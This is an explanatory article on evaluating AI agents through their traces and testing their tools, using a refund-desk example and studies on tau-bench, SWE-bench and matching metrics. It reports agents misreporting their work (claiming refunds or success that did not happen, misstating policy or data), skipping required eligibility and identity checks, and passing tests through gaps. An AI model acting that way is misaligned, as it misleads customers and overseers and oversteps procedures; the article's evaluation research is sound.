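# Evaluating AI agents by their traces, and testing their tools separately

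## What an agent's trace records

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. A chatbot answers a request with text, whereas an agent may search a database, read the results, decide what to do next and then change something in the world, such as by booking a flight, editing a file or paying out money. An agent's trace, or trajectory, is the record of everything it did in one run. Evaluating an agent by its trace means scoring that record as well as the final result. Much of an agent is also ordinary software, which engineers can test without the language model to help find which part caused a failure.

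### The parts of an agent and the loop they run in

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money by itself. The code around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions and the history so far, parses the output, runs the tools and keeps state. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, such as an order lookup or a payment. The environment is whatever the tools read and change, such as a customer database, a file system or a website.

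*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on checking whether a change has made an agent worse, defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, tools, language model (with version and sampling settings) and orchestration logic, which is roughly the harness. Changing any of these makes a different agent, so a test score applies to the specific combination tested. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together.

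The parts work in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and names a tool with its arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. Each round is called a step, and the tool's result is called an observation. The loop stops when the model gives a final reply or the harness reaches the step limit.

This pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had mostly kept the two separate. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned in writing before it answered, but without looking anything up. Other systems had a model choose actions without reasoning in words about its goals. At time *t*, an agent has a context *cₜ*, the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. *ReAct* combines reasoning and acting by enlarging that set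 to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where it can influence later choices.

The first experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no further training. The prompt contained worked examples of thoughts, actions and observations written by people. There were six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The model had three text commands. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` returned the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish` submitted the answer. On these tasks, the model wrote a thought before every action. On longer tasks, a household text game and a shopping site, it chose when to write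 one.

Adding thoughts to actions raised the score slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA and from 58.9% to 60.9% on Fever. On HotpotQA, plain chain-of-thought without tools did better, at 29.4%. ReAct had larger margins on the game and the shopping site, where it beat systems trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed such gains to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action. The loop is still in use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer models that reason between tool calls without worked examples in the prompt.

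### How traces differ now

A ReAct trace was a single stretch of text, and the harness had to extract the commands from it. Today a tool call is usually a separate piece of structured data. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the exchange. The developer describes each tool by a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. The model returns a call with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The developer's application then runs the tool and sends the result back under the same identifier, and the model either answers or makes further calls. Because the application runs the tool, it can log the inputs and outputs itself, so an evaluator does not have to rely on the model's account of them.

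One response from the model can contain no call, one call or several in parallel. The model writes all the arguments in a parallel batch before it receives any of the results. If a trace shows an eligibility check and a refund in the same batch, the agent requested the refund without waiting for the result of the check.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a newer arrangement in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools, using loops and conditions if needed. Intermediate results can stay inside the program's runtime, and the model receives only the program's output. An evaluator who collects only the text in the model's context will therefore miss part of the trace. Each nested call has a field linking it to the program that made it, so the trace is a tree rather than a flat list. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that write data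 or need approval, which would normally include a refund.

The reasoning has become harder to see. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models return an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer passes back unchanged so that the model can continue after a tool call. Some of these models also write progress updates between calls for the person watching. When summaries are switched on, these updates look the same in the record as summarised reasoning.

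OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning on its hosted models, gives summaries only on request and passes reasoning between calls in encrypted form. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host them can return the full text. The "thought" in a current trace may therefore be the model's own words, another model's summary, a note for the user or nothing at all. Even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

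### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes a trace as

τ = (*g*, *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *a*)

where *g* is the goal the agent received, *a* is its final reply, and each step *sₜ* is a triple (*hₜ*, *cₜ*, *oₜ*): a thought, a tool call and an observation. (Here *c* stands for the call, not for the context as in ReAct.) The call consists of a tool and its arguments. With parallel calls a step has several pairs of call and observation, and with hidden reasoning *hₜ* may be empty, but the scheme still holds.

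Other definitions divide the same material differently. Bhardwaj's definition records a step's action (reason, call a tool or respond), the tool if there was one, the output, and the tokens, time or money used. This helps measure how much a run used or how far two versions of an agent differ in behaviour. Mohammadi's triple separates what the agent wrote, what it did and what it found out, which is more useful for deciding whether a step was correct.

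The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, and it is not part of the trace. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A trace usually contains evidence about the outcome, such as a confirmation from the booking tool, but a faulty tool can return "success" without having saved anything. An evaluator therefore has to query the database to learn the outcome, normally with a state check, a program that compares the final state with the expected one.

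A good result does not guarantee a good trace. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct runs with correct HotpotQA answers and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought.

### The refund desk

Mohammadi built a small customer-support environment to test which evaluators detect a single error planted in an otherwise correct run. In it, an agent uses seven tools to handle refund requests for an online retailer.

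| Tool | Arguments | Purpose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_customer` | email | finds the customer's record | no such customer |
| `lookup_order` | order number | returns the order | no such order |
| `get_policy` | product code | returns the refund policy for an item | no such product |
| `check_eligibility` | order number | decides whether a refund is due, and how much | no such order |
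| `issue_refund` | order number, amount in euros | pays the money | unknown order, order already refunded, or an amount that is not positive or exceeds the order total |
| `escalate` | reason | passes the case on | never |
| `reply` | text | answers the customer | never |

The agent must follow a written procedure when using these tools. It must identify the customer before acting on the order, look up the order before judging it, and read the policy for the item. It must confirm that the customer is eligible before issuing a refund, and then refund the exact amount authorised. If the customer is not eligible, it escalates. Every argument the agent passes to a tool must come from the request or an earlier observation, and its closing reply may state only what the observations support.

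Refund requests fall into six scenarios. In one, the customer is due the full price, and in another, the retailer keeps a restocking fee of 5, 10 or 15%. The other four call for escalation: the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the retailer has already refunded it. A fixed six-step script gives a correct run in every scenario. The example below shows this script for an order with a 10% fee, using made-up names and amounts. The goal is to handle Ana's refund request for order 1042.

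| Step | Thought | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Find out who is asking | `get_customer(Ana's email)` | Ana's customer record |
| 1 | Find the order | `lookup_order(1042)` | Ana's order; product KETTLE-07; total EUR 120.00 |
| 2 | Read the policy for this product | `get_policy(KETTLE-07)` | 30-day window; 10% restocking fee |
| 3 | Confirm before paying | `check_eligibility(1042)` | eligible; authorised amount EUR 108.00 |
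| 4 | Pay the authorised amount | `issue_refund(1042, 108.00)` | refund made |
| 5 | Tell the customer | `reply(text)` | sent |

Final reply: "I have refunded EUR 108.00 for order 1042, which is the price less a 10% restocking fee."

The trace shows where each argument came from. The email address and order number came from the request, the product code from step 1 and the amount from step 3. The outcome is a single refund of EUR 108.00 on order 1042. In the four scenarios without a refund, the agent calls `escalate` instead of `issue_refund` at step 4, and the other steps stay in the same order.

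The payment tool does not check eligibility. It would have accepted any positive amount up to EUR 120.00, including 108.00 from an agent that had skipped step 3. Mohammadi made it permissive on purpose, reasoning that a real payments interface behaves the same way. The procedure is written in the agent's instructions, but nothing in the environment enforces it.

### Tasks, trials and graders

In Anthropic's vocabulary, a task, such as Ana's request, is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of a trial, and it may be a program, a person or a language model. A language model used as a grader is called a judge. One task can have several graders. Anthropic's sample for a refund task combines a state check (the ticket is resolved and the refund processed), a list of required tool calls, a limit of ten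 turns, and a rubric that a judge uses to decide, among other things, whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

One trial is weak evidence of how well an agent performs, because the same agent can handle the same request differently each time. Bhardwaj attributes this to random sampling of the model's words, the provider's updates to the model, variation in tool response times and context window effects. He estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real fall. With fewer trials, he argues, the right verdict is often "inconclusive" rather than pass or fail.

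Two measures summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass to the power k", is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

With *p* = 0.75 and three trials, pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while pass@3 is about 98%. The gap widens as *k* grows. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good attempt is enough, as when a programmer can choose among several proposed solutions, and pass^k for agents that serve customers. Pass^k suits the refund desk because a failed attempt may already have paid out the wrong sum, and a later success would not recover the money.

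The formulas assume that trials are independent, so every trial needs a fresh environment. If the refund from the first trial stays in the database, the agent in the second trial finds an order that has already been refunded, and the correct answer is now to escalate. Success rates also differ between tasks, so each task's rate has to be raised to the power before the results are averaged. An agent that always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another has an average success rate of 75%. Its pass^3 values are 100% and 12.5%, which average 56%, whereas cubing the 75% average would give 42%.

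### Three things to test

An outcome test checks the refund desk's database for one payment of EUR 108.00 on order 1042. A trace test checks the steps, for instance that the eligibility check came before the payment and that the reply agrees with the observations. A third kind of test checks each non-model part separately: the tools, the tool descriptions the model reads, and the harness. Without running a language model, an engineer can call `check_eligibility` on an order whose refund window closed last month and see whether it rejects the order.

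The ReAct experiments already gave a reason for tests of this third kind. Yao and colleagues also read 50 ReAct runs with wrong HotpotQA answers, and attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The search command was deliberately weak and relied mostly on exact page names, so a failed search could mean either that the model wrote a poor query or that the tool missed a page it should have found. Running the same queries on the search tool alone, and comparing the results with what Wikipedia contains, would help separate the two causes.

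## What scoring only the outcome misses

Evaluators who ignore the trace usually score a run in one of three ways. Answer matching compares the agent's reply with an expected answer, either as a whole or by searching the reply for a required string. A state check compares the final database with the expected one. A reply-only judge reads the request and the final reply and decides whether the agent dealt with the request. Strictly speaking, only the state check measures the outcome, because the other two methods rely on the agent's account of it.

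The table below applies all three to faulty runs on Ana's request, where the correct result is a refund of EUR 108.00. It assumes that answer matching searches the reply for "108.00".

| What the agent did | Answer matching | State check | Reply-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the eligibility check, then paid and reported EUR 108.00 | pass | pass | pass |
| Paid EUR 108.00, but told Ana that the fee was 15% | pass | pass | probably pass |
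| Paid nothing, but reported a refund of EUR 108.00 | pass | fail | probably pass |
| Paid and reported EUR 120.00 | fail | fail | probably pass |

An agent that skips the eligibility check can still refund the right amount, because it gets the price from the order lookup and the fee from the policy. The payment tool accepts the call, the database holds the same refund as after a correct run, and Ana receives the same message, so no method that uses only the database state and the reply can distinguish the two runs. But on an order whose refund window has closed, the same agent might pay out money that the retailer does not owe.

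Answer matching has further faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that a search for a required string can accept a reply that negates the string or lists every possible answer. Matching can also reject correct work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the other two, which were $402 and $306. The agent correctly answered $708, made all the expected tool calls and left the database in the right state, but the run failed because the benchmark required the string "1628".

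### τ-bench and its state check

Much of the evidence on what state checks miss comes from τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) and its successors. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot read. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database. Some of the policy's rules are built into the tools, but the agent must apply others itself, such as how many free bags a passenger gets.

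When the conversation ends, a program computes the score

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where both factors are 0 or 1. The action factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The output factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain required strings. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The run succeeds if the agent's only change to the database is the return of the bottle to her credit card, and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up whatever it likes and hold the conversation in any order.

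Scoring by the final state works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times with an early agent to find faulty tasks. The preparation was slow, but it made scoring fast, with no need for human judgement. They acknowledged that a score of 1 might be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, since an agent could issue a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, a step the policy requires.

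Later work suggests that an agent can also follow a reasonable reading of an ambiguous policy and still end in a state that is scored as wrong. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the maintainers of a later version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The revised set still includes two tasks that depend on the same policy clause, but the agent should allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

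τ-bench also introduced pass^k. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. With four trials and *k* = 4, the average over tasks is simply the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded every time. In 2024, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail trials, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

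### Agents that do nothing

In some airline tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%.

The refund desk has the same weakness. Four of its six scenarios call for escalation and no payment. If the scenarios were equally common and the evaluator checked only for payments, an agent that did nothing would score 67%. A better outcome test, such as one that requires a recorded escalation and a reply giving the reason, would solve most of this problem. The score therefore shows the risk of checking too little of the final state, but by itself gives little reason to read traces.

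### False success

An agent can also report that it has completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

Advani collected 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, which adds a telecom domain to the original retail and airline ones. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents succeeded in 82% of them, far more often than GPT-4o had on the original benchmark. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to reason that an action had worked instead of checking.

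False success varied even more by domain. It made up 45% of failures in airline and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and see the results. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only domain with such a check, and it had only 15 cases, so the cause could equally be something else about telecom tasks.

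To label the runs, Advani searched the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. The method can still count a run in which the agent did act but got a detail wrong. A second set of runs doesn't depend on wording. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, some coding agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 76% recorded success. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded failure, because the others recorded success whenever they finished.

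A state check catches every false success if the expected state is right. Methods that rely on what the agent says can miss them, and language-model judges were poor at detecting them. This matters most after deployment, because a company handling live requests rarely has a prepared list of correct final states.

### Corrupt success

State checks have the opposite weakness: they pass runs that reach the right state in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success. They tested three models from 2025, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the policy, information about the correct result and the whole transcript, and scored each run 1 or 0 on several questions. Six of these decide whether a success counts:

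- Policy compliance (*I*pc): did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Policy faithfulness (*I*pf): did it describe the policy correctly?
- Execution consistency (*I*ec): did it do what it said it had done, and report what it did?
- Data faithfulness (*I*df): did it report the tools' data correctly?
- Intent adherence (*I*intent): did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Question fulfilment (*I*qf): did it answer the customer's direct questions, or explain why not?

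If *U* is τ-bench's own score, the gated score is

*U*′ = *U* × *I*pc × *I*pf × *I*ec × *I*df × *I*intent × *I*qf.

Since every factor is 0 or 1, a single violation turns a success into a failure. The table gives the results before and after gating.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success rate | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.68 → 0.16 |
| Retail, pass^4 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.03 |
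| Airline, success rate | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Airline, pass^4 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.02 |

GPT-5 had the lowest share of corrupt successes, about 27% in both domains, and Mistral had the highest, 76% in retail and 78% in airline. Gating also changed the order of the models. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before gating (0.68 to 0.61) but lower after it (0.16 to 0.27). Gating lowered GPT-5's retail pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.24, so the best of the three models handled only about a quarter of the tasks properly in all four attempts.

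The models made different kinds of errors. In the airline domain, Kimi most often misdescribed the policy, which accounted for 48% of its violations. Mistral more often got data wrong, such as quoting a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. GPT-5 most often took actions or made decisions that the policy did not allow.

Some of these errors could do real damage. In one airline run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, and then passed the case to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as it should have been, so the run scored 1. In another, Kimi rebooked a customer on the right flights but told him one of them left at 5 PM, when the tool had returned 23:00.

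### How well the result holds up

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, so its verdicts need checking. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 124. Counting the other seven as successes would raise the models' gated success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, so false alarms explain very little of the drop in that domain.

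This check covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed as the judge. If it missed many, corrupt success is more common than the table suggests. If it judged its own runs more leniently than other models' runs, that also accounts for part of GPT-5's lead.

The most striking results, GPT-5's fall in pass^4 and the reversed ranking, come from retail, where the researchers did not read every flagged run. They checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings and confirmed 89%. If 11% of the flagged retail runs were clean, the gated rates would be roughly 0.31 for Kimi and 0.22 for Mistral, and the ranking would still reverse. Pass^4 is more sensitive to false alarms, since one in four trials is enough to remove a task.

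The benchmark partly caused a few of the violations. In one airline run, GPT-5 refused several requests that the policy forbade, then offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The judge flagged the missing booking. The state check passed the run because the database had not changed, and would have failed it if the agent had made the booking.

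More importantly, the gate treats every violation as equally serious, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In one run, Kimi said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and did not mention an exception for cabin upgrades. It lost as much credit as it would have for inventing a refund. So 27–78% is the share of successes with any fault in the agent's conduct, and the share with a fault that a company would not tolerate is probably lower.

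*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting only the fault in the refund example, where an agent changes the database without first looking up the facts that determine whether the policy allows the change. For example, an airline customer might ask to cancel a reservation and say that she made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and some agents accepted such claims without checking the booking time. If the claim was true, the final state was still correct.

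The researchers had six models attempt 50 airline tasks four times each, and used a program to check each trace for the required lookups. In 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database, the agent reached the right state without making those lookups. The agents most often skipped checking that a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it. The 8% to 17% range is well below that of Cao and colleagues, as expected, because the count leaves out everything the agent said. It is better evidence of how often agents skip required lookups, the shortcut a refund desk should worry about.

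### A long list of violations is not always a serious one

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, instead checked as many rules as they could find. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then to check the trace against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

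Most of the violations AgentPex found in Claude's runs were of a formatting rule that told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. This rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations across all 140 Claude runs, successful or not. GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times and o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying who they were, which it did seven times. Counting violations would make Claude look much worse than o4-mini, although most companies would rather accept an extra sentence before a tool call than a missing identity check.

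The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how often outcome scoring hides something important. A violation rate doesn't mean much until someone has decided which rules are binding. AgentPex weights some rules more than others, but its extracted rules overlap, so one mistake can lower an agent's score twice. Sharma and colleagues also warn that developers will stop reading alerts if they receive one for every small deviation.

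### Lucky passes in software engineering

Coding agents usually have no customer to mislead and few procedural rules to break. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, and a run passes if the changed code passes the project's tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents built on eight models reached passing solutions. It scored each run for order, wasted effort and similarity to other successful runs on the same task, and called a passing run a "lucky pass" if its score fell below a fixed threshold. By this definition, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

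The label covers several different things:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| A short run in which the agent never verified its change | 19 |
| A valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 valid but unusual solutions arguably should not be counted, and without them the rate is 9.4%. The 41 partial fixes are the most serious group because they may leave the software broken. Better outcome tests would catch them, though, without anyone reading a trace. Zhu and colleagues had also criticised SWE-bench Verified for insufficient tests.

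In the remaining 66 runs, the complaint is only about the process. Whether that matters depends on what the runs are for. A developer who wants one working patch can ignore a clumsy search for it. Sahoo and colleagues point out that developers also use passing runs to train new models, which may learn the same flawed methods, and that trial and error becomes risky when an agent's actions are hard to undo.

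### From these findings to the case for traces

The case for scoring traces rests on several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that, in some tasks, doing the job properly takes more than reaching the right final state. This is true of the refund desk by stipulation, because the written procedure requires certain steps and forbids unsupported statements. A sceptic could answer that the procedure is only a means, and that the order of the tool calls does not matter if the retailer always pays the right refunds and its customers always receive true information. That is a fair objection to the rule about message format, but a weaker one to the eligibility check. The check exists to protect the retailer when a customer is mistaken or lying, and the agent cannot know in advance when that will be.

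A proper run and an improper one can end with the same final state and reply, and any score that depends only on those two things must then be the same for both. How often real agents produce such pairs has to be measured. *Near-Miss* gives the most useful figure for skipped checks, 8–17%. Cao and colleagues report higher rates, which also include misstatements to customers, some harmful and some trivial.

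The argument also requires that better outcome tests could not close the gap, but for skipped checks they might close much of it. An evaluator can add test cases in which customers lie about their booking date or the refund window has closed. An agent that skips a required check will then make forbidden changes and fail the state check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides some support for this approach. Two people labelled 120 runs on τ²-bench and agreed on final labels after discussion. They identified 11 runs in which the agent had made a change that it should not have made at all, and all 11 had failed the state check.

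This remedy works only if the test includes the cases where the missing check matters, and if the agent behaves the same way in those cases as in others. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it had a near miss, so one rate may be a poor guide to the other. A more varied set of customers also doesn't help a state check detect misinformation. When the agent should leave the database alone, a false statement about the policy doesn't change the database.

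The least secure claim is that evaluators can recognise violations when they read the trace. Im's two annotators, who had the policy and the full transcript, judged whether the agent had complied with the policy. They initially agreed on only 65% of the runs, and on 74% after a meeting to align their criteria and a second round of labelling. Measured against the final labels, none of the four automatic methods that Im tested did better than a rule that calls every run compliant. Questions that a program can settle, such as whether one tool call came before another, are more promising, but the program has to be correct. When Rabinovich and colleagues checked two versions of their search program against about 400 hand-labelled runs, one version made no errors, but well over half of the other's alarms were false.

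These findings support adding traces to outcome tests where binding rules apply or where people act on what the agent tells them, but they don't support dropping the outcome tests. In Advani's false successes, someone who read only the conversation would often have thought the agent had succeeded, while comparing the database with the expected state showed immediately that it had failed.

### When the outcome is enough

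Scoring only the outcome is enough when the evaluator can check the result completely, no rule governs how the agent gets there, and the steps along the way are harmless. A computer-checked proof meets these conditions, because the proof checker accepts only valid proofs and earlier failed attempts don't make a valid proof any worse. The same applies to factoring a large number, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Writing code in an isolated environment comes close if the tests are thorough and the developer wants only the code. In such cases a trace may still help explain a failure or reduce costs, but penalising an unusual route would be a mistake. This fits Anthropic's general advice to grade results rather than paths.

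Engineers can also redesign a task so that the outcome reveals more. If Mohammadi's payment tool ran the eligibility check itself and rejected ineligible orders, skipping the step would no longer put the retailer's money at risk, and a state check would be enough for that rule. The closing reply to Ana would still need its own test.

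## Comparing a run with a reference path

One way to score a trace is to write a correct sequence of tool calls in advance, called the reference path, and have a program compare the agent's calls with it. The comparison takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. For Ana's request, the six calls in the earlier script can serve as the reference path.

### The matching metrics

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* and LangChain's *AgentEvals*, the guides to two evaluation tools, define five pass-or-fail comparisons between them.

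| Comparison | A run passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact match (Google), strict (LangChain) | it has the same calls as the reference, in the same order |
| In-order match (Google) | it has every reference call in the reference order, with or without extra calls |
| Any-order match (Google), superset (LangChain) | it has every reference call in any order, with or without extra calls |
| Unordered (LangChain) | it has the same calls as the reference in any order, and no others |
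| Subset (LangChain) | it has no calls from outside the reference, even if some reference calls are missing |

Google's any-order match allows extra calls, but LangChain's unordered match does not. LangChain's strict mode also compares the sequence of messages, though not their wording, so an agent that puts two calls in one message can fail if the reference has them in separate messages. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* and *Evaluation Criteria*, which documents Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describe the same three comparisons that Google Cloud uses. ADK applies exact match by default, scores each turn of a conversation separately and averages the results.

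Two further measures give partial credit:

precision = (agent's calls that also appear in the reference) / (all the agent's calls)

recall = (reference calls that the agent also made) / (all the reference calls)

Unneeded calls lower precision, and missing calls lower recall. Microsoft's evaluator also reports the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

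### Repeated calls

Suppose the agent makes all six reference calls but looks up order 1042 twice. Both lookups "appear in the reference", so on a literal reading of the definition precision is 7/7, and it would stay perfect however many times the agent repeated the lookup. If each reference call can match only one of the agent's calls, the second lookup is an extra and precision is 6/7. Google Cloud's definitions don't specify which reading applies.

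Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* describes another open-source package, which makes a more exact comparison. It compares multisets, collections in which duplicates count, so a reference with two searches requires two searches in the run. LangChain's version for the Elixir programming language also requires the same number of calls in its strict and unordered modes.

Pydantic also leaves out calls that ended in an error, unless the developer asks for them. This makes sense for a lookup that timed out and then succeeded, but less so for payments. If the agent tries to refund Ana twice, the payment tool rejects the second attempt because the order has already been refunded. If the tool raises an error instead of returning the rejection as an ordinary result, the comparison leaves out the second attempt and the run looks perfect.

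### When two calls count as the same

A comparison also needs a rule for arguments. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if they have the same tool and identical arguments. The developer can relax this for all tools or for one, by ignoring the arguments, comparing only some of them, or supplying a function that decides whether they match. LangChain's example is a function that accepts "san francisco" for "San Francisco". The refund desk needs an exception for `reply`, because two correct messages to Ana will rarely have the same wording. But if the evaluator ignores the text, a run in which the agent pays EUR 108.00 and tells Ana that the fee was 15% still matches the reference.

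Pydantic's path comparison uses only the names of the tools, and a separate check inspects the arguments of one chosen call. In the guide's example, this check confirms that `issue_refund` received order number 12345 and, by default, ignores any argument the developer didn't list. If the refund desk used this check unchanged, the check would accept a payment to Ana of either EUR 120.00 or EUR 108.00. Ragas, another evaluation library, combines the two checks by multiplying the accuracy of the arguments by 1 if the calls are in the right sequence and by 0 if they are not.

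### Four runs on Ana's request

The table below applies these metrics to four runs, all of which pay EUR 108.00.

- Run A makes all six reference calls and also reads the policy for a second item.
- Run B skips the eligibility check.
- Run C checks eligibility before reading the policy instead of after.
- Run D pays first and checks eligibility afterwards.

Runs A and C are harmless. The written procedure requires the agent to read the policy and check eligibility, in either order, before paying. Runs B and D are dangerous because both agents paid without confirming that Ana was eligible. The comparison in the table covers names and arguments but not the text of the reply, and each reference call can match only one call in the run.

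| | A (harmless) | B (dangerous) | C (harmless) | D (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| In-order match | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Any-order match | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Unordered | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Subset | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Precision | 6/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 with order | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

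The last row uses Pydantic's method for taking order into account. It finds the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both sequences, then divides the length of that series by the length of each sequence to get precision and recall. Swapping two neighbouring calls leaves five of the six calls in the series, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6.

No row separates the harmless runs from the dangerous ones. F1 barely distinguishes Run A from Run B, and both would pass at a threshold of 0.9. Precision and subset match rank those two runs in the wrong order. When F1 accounts for order, Run D scores lower than Run B, even though Run D did at least check eligibility eventually, and the harmless Run C scores the same as Run D.

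These formulas give every call the same weight, but an unneeded policy lookup takes a fraction of a second, whereas a missing eligibility check can cost the retailer the price of the order. In a plain-language explanation of its metrics, Google Cloud says that an agent with high recall is "unlikely to miss crucial steps". Run B had a recall of 83%, and the only step it missed was a crucial one.

Subset match is more useful in the four scenarios that require escalation. Their reference paths contain no payment, so any call to `issue_refund` fails the run, even if the agent made every other call correctly.

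### TRAJECT-Bench

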